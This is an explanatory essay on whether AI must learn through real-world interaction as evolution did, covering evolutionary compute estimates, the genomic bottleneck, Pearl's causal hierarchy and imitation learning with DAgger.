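# Must AI learn from the real world, as evolution did?

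## What is the argument that AI must wait for the real world?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine whose abilities are as flexible and wide-ranging as a person's. Researchers disagree about how soon anyone could build one, and one reason for expecting a long wait comes from biology. The only general intelligence that everyone accepts as such, that of humans and other animals, evolved over hundreds of millions of years while living creatures dealt with real predators, weather and hunger. Some people infer that a machine would have to go through something comparable, and that faster computers would not help much because they do not make the world run faster.

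Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. General intelligence has arisen only through evolution.
2. Evolution worked by testing creatures live: those that coped with their surroundings left more offspring.
3. Nothing can become intelligent without interaction, meaning a loop in which a learner acts, observes what follows and changes as a result.
4. The interaction has to be with the real world, which runs at its own speed.
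5. So AI must wait.

The first two steps of the argument are claims about history. How intelligence arose does not show how it has to arise, so the argument depends mostly on its claims about interaction and the real world.

### Who argues this

Grady Booch, a software engineer and IBM Fellow, gave a much-simplified version of the argument in a 2023 conversation that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published in his newsletter. Booch said that evolution needed about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to the present, and that he did not think anyone could "compress the remaining software problems" of AGI into the next few decades. He called the difficulty "a problem of architecture", meaning that nobody knows how to fit reasoning, memory, planning and the rest into one working whole, and he used evolution's slowness to indicate how hard that is. His remark is a reason to expect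 AGI to arrive late, but he was not talking about live testing, and the remark leaves open whether a machine has to learn in the real world.

A forum commenter who writes as ekka came closer to the full argument, saying that evolution runs an enormous number of trials in parallel in a complex, interactive and changing environment. Copying such an environment would take a huge amount of computation, and ekka asked why anyone should be confident of finding a design for general intelligence much more efficiently. In *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines* (2020), the philosopher Oisin Deery argued that survival needs are what most fundamentally shape a natural species' intelligence. Artificial systems face no such pressure, so their builders would have to supply an equivalent, and he held that they currently cannot.

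Another version of the argument hardly depends on evolution. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, listed the "speed of the outside world" among the things that would hold back even a very capable AI. He is not sceptical about fast progress, but he wrote that intelligent agents need to interact with the world to get things done and to learn, and that the physical world limits how fast they can do either.

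### Two loops in nature, and several methods in machines

Evolution involves two loops, one inside the other. The outer loop is selection across generations, in which creatures vary, some leave more offspring than others, and offspring inherit their parents' genes. The inner loop is learning within a single life, which *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (2024) defines as a change in the nervous system that shows up as altered behaviour due to experience. The outer loop produced the inner one, since the ability to learn is an adaptation to complex surroundings.

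The genome links evolution to learning, but it is far too small to list a brain's connections one by one. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) models evolution and learning as nested loops joined by the genome, and proposes that this limited capacity favours simple, reusable circuits. The genome still passes on a good deal of innate ability. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) gives the examples of newly hatched turtles heading out to sea and mice reacting to looming shapes, and neither behaviour seems to need teaching.

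The argument depends on how much of intelligence came from evolution, the outer loop, and how much from the inner loop of learning within a lifetime. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argued in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour is not the product of clever learning. Animals start life with highly structured wiring, which lets them learn very fast. The AI researcher Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, stressed how much people learn within their lives. He calculated that even at a conservative two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, during which selection shifts the balance of genes only slightly. Culture then passes part of that learning on to the children. Both views can be partly right, since Zador wrote about animals in general and Pope about people. If intelligence came mostly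 from evolution, a machine needs some substitute for all that selection. But if it came mostly from lifetime learning and culture, 300 million years is a poor guide to how long a machine would need.

Evolutionary algorithms copy the outer loop directly. They make random variants of a program, score each one and keep the best as parents for the next round. The method is attractive because Darwinian evolution shaped natural nervous systems. Still, *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities* (2013) noted that artificially evolved networks remained much smaller and less organised than biological ones. It also noted that most of those grown by rules modelled on biological development could not change during the "lifetime" of the agent they controlled, which means they had no inner loop.

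Gradient descent, the standard method in modern AI, calculates how to adjust each part of a model. Suppose a model is given "the cat sat on the" from its training text and assigns the next word, "mat", a probability of 5 per cent. For each of the model's adjustable numbers, or parameters, the training program calculates which small change would have raised that probability. It then makes all the changes at once, even if there are billions of parameters. An evolutionary algorithm would have to try random changes and test only whether each altered model did better as a whole.

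Developers pretrain large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by applying gradient descent to a huge amount of text. People wrote this text beforehand, so the model's predictions don't change what comes next in it. In reinforcement learning, however, a system's actions affect what it faces next. When a chess program makes a move, it changes the position it has to play from, and a win at the end counts as a reward that makes the winning moves more likely in future. Reinforcement learning often uses gradient descent to adjust the system's parameters based on the reward.

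*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) contrasts language models with animals. Biological learning happens on timescales that range from seconds, when an animal gets used to a stimulus, through hours and years to the millennia of evolution. The paper describes language models as having only two: a long, expensive pretraining, and then use, which is fast but doesn't change the parameters.

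### Where each step meets resistance

*Bounded Alignment* (2025) starts from the claim that general intelligence has arisen only through evolution. It treats animals with brains as the only existing general intelligence, and says that such intelligence emerges from the interaction between an agent's particular form and its environment. Fellous and colleagues likewise observed that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and hypothesised that embodiment is necessary. But these examples all share one history. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) replied that we can't conclude that intelligence requires a living body just because every intelligent agent so far has had one. They see survival as a very difficult goal pursued over a long time in a changing environment, and think a different goal of sufficient difficulty might also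 lead to intelligence.

Few dispute that evolution tested creatures in the real world, but people disagree about whether AI has to repeat the tests. Humans have written down a great deal of what they learned by acting in the world, and a machine can read it. The main reply to the claim that intelligence requires interaction is therefore that recorded data may be enough. Ma and Narayanan accept only part of this reply. They argue that prediction needs no interaction, as the fluency of language models demonstrates, but that understanding causes requires it, because a learner has to see which changes in its surroundings come from its own actions.

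Ma and Narayanan accept that AI needs interaction but deny that it must be physical. Programs have reached superhuman strength in chess and Go by trial and error inside the game. If any sufficiently rich and consistent environment will do, developers can build artificial ones and run them as fast as their hardware allows. Specialists in reinforcement learning, among them David Silver and Richard Sutton in 2026, disagree about whether an artificial world can ever be rich enough.

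The last step, from the pace of the world to a long wait for AI, depends on an unstated assumption that no other method gets more out of the same experience than natural selection did. Ekka, who pressed the argument from evolution, conceded that deliberately breeding the most intelligent individuals in each generation might get from chimpanzee to human level in much less time. An engineer can also trace a fault to its cause and fix it, whereas evolution depended on a lucky mutation. Marcus answered Booch with a case from the history of science. Biologists were stuck for as long as they believed that genes consisted of protein. Oswald Avery identified DNA as the material in 1944, and by 1983 the field had the double helix, the genetic code and a method for copying DNA at will. Marcus reckoned that if AGI needs seven discoveries and researchers make one a decade, it will still arrive this century.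 Seven is a guess, and nobody knows the true number, but his example shows why the age of the neuron is an odd basis for estimating how long a research programme will take.

### The real world without a body

Discussions of this argument often conflate real-world interaction with embodiment. Here, real-world interaction means interaction with things that exist apart from the training set-up, such as physical objects, live websites or people. Embodiment means having a physical body with sensors and moving parts.

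Ma and Narayanan describe an agent that has no body but still learns from the real world. It is a language model running on a server, with access to the internet and a human who follows its instructions, and it has to earn a certain sum by a deadline. It might sell code fixes or small software tools, compare what each product earns, and do more of whatever pays best. The human transfers money and gets it past the checks that websites use to block bots. Its customers are real, and it has to wait for them to decide. The reverse case is a factory robot that repeats one fixed motion all day. It has a body, but nothing that happens to it changes what it does next.

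The argument depends heavily on what counts as embodiment. Fellous and colleagues count a simulated creature in a simulated world as embodied, provided that its actions affect what it senses, so their hypothesis that intelligence needs embodiment does not by itself imply that AI must learn in the physical world. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) sets out a far more demanding idea, that the limits of a biological body, including the energy it needs, are part of what intelligence is. The same paper rates embodiment as more contested than two other proposed requirements, causal reasoning and symbol grounding.

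Grounding is the link between symbols and the things or consequences they stand for. Someone who has only a dictionary in a language they cannot read can look up word after word without ever learning what any of them refers to. Many authors think that a body supplies this link, but it could also come from elsewhere. When a program writes code and runs it, the word "error" goes with something that actually happens, and Ma and Narayanan hold that such consistent feedback from outside the symbols is enough for grounding.

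### What "must" can mean

The claim that AI must learn from the real world can mean at least three different things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

People who make this argument may mean that no intelligence of any kind is possible without learning from the real world. Fellous and colleagues hypothesise something like this about embodiment. Deery's claim is narrower. He wrote about machines that are intelligent in anything like the way evolved animals are, which doesn't rule out machines that are intelligent in some other way.

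People who say AI must wait for the real world may mean that particular skills require it. A company's unwritten habits appear in no training text, and a tool that works in tests can still prove unreliable in an office. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the future of AI products, makes both points and concludes that progress in many domains will need feedback from real-world use. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (not the Narayanan who co-wrote Ma) wrote on a slide in *AI as Normal Technology*, "Learning from the internet is over. Now AI needs to learn by doing." His example was self-driving, which took decades. He and his co-author Sayash Kapoor later clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they expect AI's effects on society to come slowly even if its capabilities keep advancing fast. They do not predict that the capabilities will stall.

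Or they may mean only that learning from the real world is the fastest option available. Ma and Narayanan deny that intelligence needs a body, but they concede that it will probably arise first in embodied machines, because a consistent and sufficiently complex simulated environment is so hard to build. On this reading, AI "must" learn from the real world only because of engineering difficulties, which can change.

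A Go program that became superhuman with no experience beyond the board counts against the claim that all intelligence needs the real world, but it is no evidence about whether a machine can learn to run a warehouse without ever having dealt with one.

### Trials and years

Evolution's record combines the number of trials with the calendar time they took, but in a machine the two can vary independently. Ekka gives rough figures for both in the human line. Five million years since the last common ancestor with chimpanzees, at 20 years a generation, gives 250,000 generations. With a couple of thousand individuals in each, that is about 500 million lives.

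The 2,000 lives in a generation run side by side, so they add nothing to the calendar. The generations have to follow one another. Calendar time is therefore the number of rounds in sequence multiplied by the length of one round:

250,000 rounds × 20 years = 5 million years.

If the number of trials stays the same but each round takes a day, the total falls to about 685 years. At one second a round, it is just under three days. A one-second trial could not teach what a 20-year life does, and the calculation is meant only to show how much of evolution's five million years came from the time animals take to grow up and breed. The number of rounds can also fall if a learner learns more from each one, which is why Pope's 1.2 billion updates per generation matter.

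Learning from the real world is limited more by how long each round of trials takes than by how many trials can run at once. A company can run a thousand robots or a million copies of a program at the same time, but it cannot make a cell culture grow in a minute. Amodei pointed out that experiments on animals can take months and those on people often years, and that many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before. Running more copies does not shorten these waits. But he thought the limits could loosen over time, for instance if an AI found a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require a live animal.

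## What did evolution's long testing buy, and what would it cost to repeat?

In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, used the history of life to argue that AI researchers were working on the wrong problems. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, he wrote, and photosynthetic plants a billion years later. The first fish arrived around 550 million years ago and insects around 450 million. Change then came faster, with reptiles appearing 370 million years ago, mammals 250 million, the immediate forerunners of the great apes 18 million and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. Because most of that time went into developing sensing and movement, Brooks inferred that these were the hard part, and that language, reasoning and expert knowledge must be fairly simple once a creature can sense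 its surroundings and move through them well enough to survive and reproduce.

He accordingly built robots, which he called Creatures, with no central planner. The review *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes him as saying that "the state of the world determines the action of the Creature".

Hans Moravec, another roboticist, had already found grounds for optimism in the same history. Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, counted 300 million years from the first neuron to the worm, a similar period from worms to "dumb vertebrates", and 300 million more from those to people. He thought technology was covering the same ground in steps of 30 years: electronic switching by 1920, computers by 1950 and semi-intelligent machines by 1980. He expected the next step to bring "truly smart machines by 2010". Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998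 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, still used the ratio between the two timetables, writing that the capacity of computers had grown about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems.

### Does a long time mean a hard problem?

Both men used the time a step took to measure its difficulty. One weakness of this measure is that most of Brooks's 3.5 billion years passed before there were any animals. The first fish appeared about 84 per cent of the way through, and much of what evolved before them was chemistry. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that engineers can run computers on electricity and don't need to reinvent the molecules that power a cell. If the count starts with nervous systems, sensing and moving still took hundreds of millions of years to evolve and human reasoning only a few million, so Brooks's ranking holds, but by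 a much smaller margin.

A puzzle from the economist Robin Hanson, which Shulman and Bostrom quote, is a stronger objection. Someone has one hour to open five locks in a row by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about the people who succeed. In one such success, the three hardest locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The times are similar, even though the hardest of these locks was a hundred times harder than the easiest, because anyone who took much longer ran out of time. Even a lock that took a million years on average would show a similar time among the successes.

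Human observers could not exist on a planet where the steps to intelligence had failed. Because of this selection effect, if some of those steps were extremely improbable, the record would show them at roughly similar intervals, however hard each one was. Moravec's three gaps of 300 million years therefore fit a run of extraordinary luck as well as they fit steady, easy progress. The same model gives Brooks's argument slightly more support. It implies that at most one very hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees split, so human reasoning probably did not need a long series of lucky breaks, though it could still have needed one.

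Moravec's forecast also failed, as no machine of 2010 was "truly smart" in his sense. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), an early response apparently by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, had objected to his reliance on computing power. It argued that the ideas then current might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power of the day, a thousand times what Moravec thought necessary.

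The roboticists Brooks and Moravec disagreed about how hard language was. Brooks put it among evolution's simple, late additions, but Moravec in 1978 listed it with seeing and hearing among the things computers were worst at.

We can also describe what evolution's testing produced by counting changes in how brains are organised. Science in Public's *Five steps to a world of intelligent life* reports that Andrew Barron, Marta Halina and Colin Klein identified five major changes in the computational capacity of brains over a billion years. That count doesn't show how many trials each change required.

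### The price of a rerun

Shulman and Bostrom tried to estimate how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution's search. They first estimated the number of neurons alive at any one time. There are about 10^19 insects (a 1 followed by 19 zeros), and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, that makes 10^24 neurons. They multiplied this by ten to account for all other animals, which gave 10^25. The human population before agriculture had fewer than 10^18 neurons in total, a tiny fraction of that number.

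Next comes the cost of simulating one neuron, in FLOPS, or arithmetic operations per second. A very simple model needs about 1,000. A realistic electrical model needs 1.2 million, and a more detailed one another three or four orders of magnitude, meaning factors of ten. Models that treat groups of neurons as units could go two or three orders below the simple one. The range therefore runs from about 1 to about 10^10 FLOPS per neuron. Finally, the authors wanted to fit a billion years of evolution into one year of computing, which multiplies the required speed by 10^9:

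10^25 neurons × 10^9 × (1 to 10^10 FLOPS) = 10^34 to 10^44 FLOPS.

Shulman and Bostrom printed the range as 10^31 to 10^44. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too small. It would require a neuron that uses only a thousandth of an operation per second, and nothing in their list uses that little.

The error does not affect their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were improving tenfold about every 6.7 years. After a century at that rate, the supercomputer would have reached about 10^31 FLOPS, which is roughly the bottom of the printed range and a thousand times below the corrected range.

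These figures are speeds, so to compare them with AI training we need to convert them to total operations, or FLOP. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the corrected range becomes 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, one of the largest published estimates for a single training run. Rerunning evolution would take 600 trillion times as much, even at the low end of the range. A data centre that needed three months to train Grok 4 would need about 150 trillion years. Newer models may well have used more compute than Grok 4, but even a model that used a hundred times as much would leave evolution's total 6 trillion times larger.

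Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a similar calculation in 2020. Her report estimated when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six biological comparisons, or anchors, including all the computation that animals' nervous systems have performed since neurons appeared. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) lists her inputs for that anchor as a billion years (rounded to 10^16 seconds), 10^21 animals alive at a time, and 10^4 operations per second for each animal. The product is 10^41 FLOP.

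The typical animal in this sum is a nematode, a tiny worm. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes Cotra as noting that today's seven billion people perform nearly as many operations per second as all the nematodes. But for most of human history there were far fewer people, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same.

Her total is close to Shulman and Bostrom's corrected minimum. Both come to 10^25 operations for every second of evolution, and the totals differ only because a billion years is really 3 × 10^16 seconds. The agreement is weak confirmation because each total is the product of several rough guesses, and the two match only if simulating a neuron takes about one operation per second, the lowest figure on Shulman and Bostrom's list.

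Cotra reasoned that human engineers should be at least as efficient as natural selection, and that the computation evolution used is therefore a soft upper limit on what they will need. She did not predict that anyone would rerun evolution, and she gave this anchor a weight of 10 per cent. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, her full model gave a 50 per cent chance that transformative AI would be affordable by about 2052, while the evolution anchor alone reached 50 per cent only around 2090.

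In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) judged that Cotra's forecast date was about twenty years too late, mostly because she had underestimated how fast training methods improve. She assumed they improved about 30 per cent a year, but later data suggested 200 per cent. He found that the choice of anchors mattered little, since the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. By 2022, he reported, Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040.

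### Wasted selection

The total may far exceed what engineers would need, because natural selection was not directed at intelligence. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and in a deadly environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Shulman and Bostrom added that much selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the evolutionary race between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that have always been lethal also keep occurring, and each one kills another organism. A programmer running an evolutionary algorithm could rule them out after the first few failures, set progressively harder tests, and score each candidate without simulating its whole life.

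The count also includes all animals, though most were not human ancestors. A beetle that died without offspring 100 million years ago may have contributed nothing to the evolution of the brain.

The waste is hard to quantify. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that the savings could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" for all anyone knew. Reducing their corrected minimum to the size of Grok 4's training run would take about 15, near the middle of that range. The rerun would take little compute if the savings were 25 orders of magnitude, but it would still be infeasible if they were only 5.

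Anyone who shares Brooks's view can also object that some of the supposed waste was useful. If reasoning depends on perception and movement, then selection for eyes, balance and avoiding predators was needed for it to evolve. That objection doesn't apply to immune systems or to mutations that were lethal every time they occurred.

### A world that came free

The total may also be too low because it covers only brains. Real animals lived in a physical world that didn't have to be computed, but a simulation would have to compute one. Sempere made this objection to Cotra's anchor. Jennifer Lin, another critic whose review Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, said a rerun would need a complex environment, a range of possible brain designs to search, and enough of a simulated body to connect the two. She doubted that building such worlds would hold AI back, given the state of virtual reality, but thought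 that running them could take a large share of the total computation.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the computation needed to simulate the environment, but gave up after about 20 hours. Weather and rocks do not perform operations that anyone can count, and nobody knows how coarse a simulated world could be and still produce intelligence. Estimates vary enormously with the level of detail assumed. One critic in their survey, who wanted the whole Earth simulated molecule by molecule, arrived at 10^60 FLOP. Another, Ege Erdil, calculated how much computation the energy Earth receives from the Sun could support at the theoretical limit of efficiency, and got 10^45. Ahuja and Schmidt thought this limit unrealistic, so they used the rate at which a human body turns energy into computation and got 2 × 10^40, slightly less than Cotra's figure. But a rate taken from the body gives an estimate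 of how much thinking that energy could have powered, not how much computation it would take to simulate a thunderstorm.

A defender of the anchor replied to Sempere with a different calculation, which allots 4 × 10^24 operations per second to the environment. Adding this would less than double Cotra's total. Spread over the Earth's surface, it gives each 10-metre by 10-metre square roughly 10^12 operations per second, about what a good graphics card delivers. That might be enough for a detailed landscape, though the squares would still have to be joined together. But divided among 10^21 worms, it gives each worm only a few thousand operations per second.

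Shulman and Bostrom replied that the closest possible copy of nature is unlikely to be the best environment for evolving intelligence. Designers who want abstract reasoning could build a world that rewards it and leave out whatever rewards only fast reflexes. Programs already learn in very abstract settings, such as theorem provers, that take little computation to run. If this is right, simulating the environment would add only modestly to the computation needed, but the argument assumes that programs can learn what matters in a simplified world.

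Developers could also avoid the computing that simulation requires by testing robots in the real world. Shulman and Bostrom considered this in a footnote and thought it might take "millions of years to recapitulate important evolutionary developments", because the robots would have to live in real time. Under these conditions, the claim that AI must learn at the real world's pace is correct, but it assumes that the search works by natural selection and that every candidate must be tested in a physical body.

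### Was the Earth lucky?

All the estimates so far may also be too low, because they assume that one planet's worth of evolution is enough, and perhaps it usually isn't. Shulman and Bostrom described a case in which only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence. The inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had succeeded, just as they would if it succeeded everywhere. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that we have the evidence only because we exist to see it.

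In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares bat sonar with intelligence. Sonar evolved on Earth, and we could have existed without it, so its presence suggests that it is not absurdly hard to evolve. Intelligence also evolved here, but we could not have existed without it, so its presence does not support the same conclusion.

Several replies weaken this objection. One is that fairly high intelligence evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses went on to develop large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants are also intelligent, and their lines separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago. Our existence as observers did not depend on any of these animals being intelligent. Getting from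 a primitive nervous system to something like a crow therefore does not seem to require extraordinary luck. Luck could still have mattered earlier, if the worm's neurons happened to be of a kind that scales up well, or later, in the final step to human-level intelligence, which has happened only once. Humans may have prevented a second case by occupying the niche first.

The timing of human evolution also limits how much luck evolution is likely to have needed. Suppose that intelligence requires n very hard steps in sequence. On planets where all of them succeed before the planet becomes uninhabitable, the chance that they are finished by a given fraction of the habitable period is that fraction raised to the power n. Humans appeared after roughly 4.5 billion years, with about 1.1 billion left, so the fraction is about 0.8. With seven hard steps, only 21 per cent of such planets would have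 produced intelligence as early as Earth did, according to a calculation by Hanson that Shulman and Bostrom cite. With 20 steps, it would be about 1 per cent. It is therefore unlikely that evolution got through dozens of very hard steps by luck, but it may have got through a few extremely improbable ones.

A more radical reply depends on how people should reason from their own existence. If a fair coin toss creates ten people on heads and a thousand on tails, then under the Self-Indication Assumption anyone who finds that they exist should think tails a hundred times more likely, because it creates a hundred times as many people. The assumption also overwhelmingly favours worlds where intelligence evolves easily and observers are common. Shulman and Bostrom showed that it would outweigh almost any evidence to the contrary, which is why some people distrust it. By the same reasoning, anyone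 who thought there was even a slight chance that infinitely many observers like themselves exist would have to become certain of it.

Luck of this kind matters less to engineers if it came early in evolution. Shulman noted that nobody has to invent multicellular life to build AI, since computers already exist. Erdil estimated that allowing for selection effects could add up to six orders of magnitude to Cotra's figure. That is a large increase, but well within the uncertainty about how much selection was wasted.

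### How little a genome can hold

An animal's inheritance is much easier to measure than the evolutionary testing that produced it, because the whole inheritance has to fit in a fertilised egg and most of it is in the genome.

Natural selection gives very little feedback, because the number of offspring an animal leaves doesn't show which of its genes were responsible. The physicist David MacKay calculated how fast a population could gain information this way, using a simple model in which every gene contributes separately to fitness and the fitter half of each generation breeds. Without sex, the population gains about one bit per generation, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With sex, which combines good genes from two parents, the gain per generation can reach roughly the square root of the genome's size in bits.

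At the first rate, selection would have added 250,000 bits, or about 31 kilobytes, in the 250,000 generations since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. At the second, MacKay's limit for sexual species, a genome the size of ours could gain about 77,000 bits a generation, enough to fill it several times over in the same period. That limit is too high to show that selection added little information to our ancestors' genomes. Real selection is also much weaker than in MacKay's model. In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane estimated that a population could replace one gene variant with a better one only about every 300 generations, which would allow about 800 replacements since the split. Other biologists later argued that his estimated rate was too slow.

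The size of the genome sets a firmer upper limit. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each takes 2 bits to record because it is one of four letters. That comes to 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and much of it has no known function.

A human brain has around 10^11 neurons and at least 10^14 synapses, the connections between them. Zador calculated in his 2019 paper that identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would need about 3.7 × 10^15 bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, a limit Zador called the genomic bottleneck. The limit hardly matters for a very small animal such as the nematode *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons have about 7,000 synapses. A full list of those would fill well under a thousandth of its genome.

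Some of what the genome cannot list can still be inherited, because a short set of rules can produce a huge and orderly structure. Zador thought that the bottleneck had forced evolution to find such rules for wiring a brain. But the bottleneck does prevent people from inheriting detailed knowledge on the scale of an adult's memory. The particular words, faces and skills a person knows have to come from that person's own life.

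Cotra put the human brain at about 10^15 operations per second, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP over a 20-year life. Multiplying that by ekka's figure of 500 million lives gives roughly 3 × 10^32 FLOP for the stretch of evolution from the common ancestor with chimpanzees to humans.

| What a machine would have to repeat | Total FLOP | Compared with Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| One human life to the age of 20 | 6 × 10^23 | about 1/800 |
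| The human line since the split from chimpanzees | 3 × 10^32 | 600,000 times |
| All nervous systems, in Cotra's estimate | 10^41 | 200 trillion times |
| All nervous systems, in Shulman and Bostrom's corrected minimum | 3 × 10^41 | 600 trillion times |

If nearly everything that matters were learned within a life, developers would already have more than enough computing power, and the open questions would be what the machine learns from and how. Pope's comparison of learning with selection points toward this view. But a newborn's brain already has a working structure, and the first row leaves out the search that produced it. The genome's small size doesn't prove that this search was easy, just as a short combination doesn't make a safe easy to open. The lower rows estimate what the search took when evolution did it by letting animals live and die. A developer who gets an equally good starting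 point by other means doesn't have to repeat that process.

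## Why would a learner need to act instead of only watching?

A developer with enough computing power for a human lifetime of learning still has to choose what the machine learns from. It can go through recordings as fast as its processors allow, but theorists have found two reasons why recordings may not be enough. Watching often doesn't show which of two things causes the other, and a learner that copies an expert from recordings can drift into situations the expert never faced.

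### Two coins that usually match

Suppose two coins, X and Y, each come up heads half the time and match in 90 per cent of rounds. Someone who only watches and tallies the results will see both land heads in 45 per cent of rounds, both land tails in 45 per cent, and each kind of mismatch in 5 per cent.

Different mechanisms could produce this tally. X might land by chance and Y copy it nine times out of ten, or the reverse. The percentages are the same either way, so the spectator could not tell which is happening, however many more rounds they watched.

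A learner that can set X to heads can quickly tell whether X causes Y or Y causes X. If X causes Y, Y will come up heads in 90 per cent of the rounds where the learner sets X to heads. If Y causes X, setting X has no effect on Y, which will still come up heads half the time. In 20 such rounds, the learner should count about 18 heads for Y if X is the cause and about 10 if Y is. If it concludes that X is the cause whenever it counts 15 or more, it will be wrong about 1 per cent of the time when X is the cause and about 2 per cent of the time when Y is.

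Something unseen, such as a magnet under the table, might also push both coins the same way. Setting X would then leave Y at 50 per cent, as it does when Y is the cause, so the learner has to set Y as well. X will follow if Y is the cause, but not if the magnet is.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions like these into three layers, roughly seeing, doing and imagining. What a symptom reveals about a disease is a question about seeing. Whether an aspirin will cure a headache is a question about doing. Whether the aspirin cured yesterday's headache is a question about imagining, because the answer depends on what would have happened without it. Pearl writes do(X = 1) when someone has set X to 1, to distinguish this from merely observing that X = 1. Under both copying mechanisms, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.9 when the spectator sees X = 1. Given do(X = 1), it is 0.9 under one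 mechanism and 0.5 under the other.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that the coin example generalizes. They represent a system as a set of mechanisms, each of which determines one variable from other variables and chance. They showed that for any such system, there is another that would produce exactly the same observations but respond differently when someone intervenes. More observations or computing power cannot help a learner tell the two apart.

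Acting has a similar limit. If a patient died without receiving a drug, no experiment can settle whether the drug would have saved that patient, because nobody can bring the patient back and try it. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that experiments almost never determine all the answers in the imagining layer, so even a creature that spent its whole life acting in the real world would generally be unable to find them all by acting alone.

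### What can stand in for an experiment

The theorem doesn't rule out learning about causes from observation. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that some of the best-known results in their field concern when this is possible. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that working out the consequences of interventions takes assumptions beyond those needed to study associations.

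In the coin example, a spectator who knows that X always lands a second before Y can rule out that Y causes X. If the spectator also knows that nothing else affects both coins, they can conclude that X causes Y without having to act. But they need a source for that knowledge. An animal might inherit it or pick it up from earlier experience, and a machine might get it from its designer or a book.

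A learner can also use other people's experiments. If a notebook shows that someone set X to heads 20 times and that Y came up heads 18 of those times, a reader learns as much about the coins as the experimenter did. The theorem requires information about interventions, but the learner doesn't have to carry them out. The notebook has to show which values the experimenter set, since a bare list of heads and tails would look like the spectator's tally. It also covers only these two coins, so a reader who meets a new pair needs either someone else's results for that pair or the ability to experiment.

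### How small mistakes add up

In imitation learning, a program learns to copy what an expert did, but recordings of the expert may not show it how to recover from its own mistakes. Recordings of a careful driver, for example, show the car in the middle of its lane almost all the time. If a program that learned from them steers slightly wrong, the car moves towards the edge of the road, where the program has few examples to copy. It is then more likely to make another mistake, and the car may drift further.

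Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, and the program has a chance ε of making a mistake at each step in the situations the expert meets. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates their result, which is that the program could make up to T²ε more mistakes than the expert over the whole run. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, that is 1,000 mistakes, so the guarantee doesn't rule out that a program that errs once in a thousand steps on the expert's route will get every step wrong when it drives.

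To see where the square comes from, suppose the program never recovers from its first mistake. In a run of 1,000 steps, a mistake at step 10 ruins almost the entire run, while one at step 990 ruins only the end. Averaged over all the times the first mistake could happen, about 368 steps are bad. In a run of 100 steps the average is only about 5, so making the run ten times longer produces about 75 times as many bad steps.

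Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The program first learns from the expert's recordings, then performs the task itself. The expert gives the right action for every situation the program gets into. The program then retrains on the old and new examples together and repeats the process. If it tends to drift towards the edge of the road, it soon has plenty of examples of how to steer back.

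The extra penalty under DAgger is of order uTε, plus an amount that doesn't grow with the length of the run. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can correct a mistake at once, u is about 1, and uTε in the example is also 1. But if a mistake sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and interaction gives no better guarantee than watching. Also, ε now measures errors in the situations the learner gets itself into, which may be harder to handle than the expert's.

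| Steps in the run (ε = 0.001) | Most extra mistakes, watching only (T²ε) | A learner that never recovers | DAgger's main term (uTε), if u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | about 5 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 368 | 1 |

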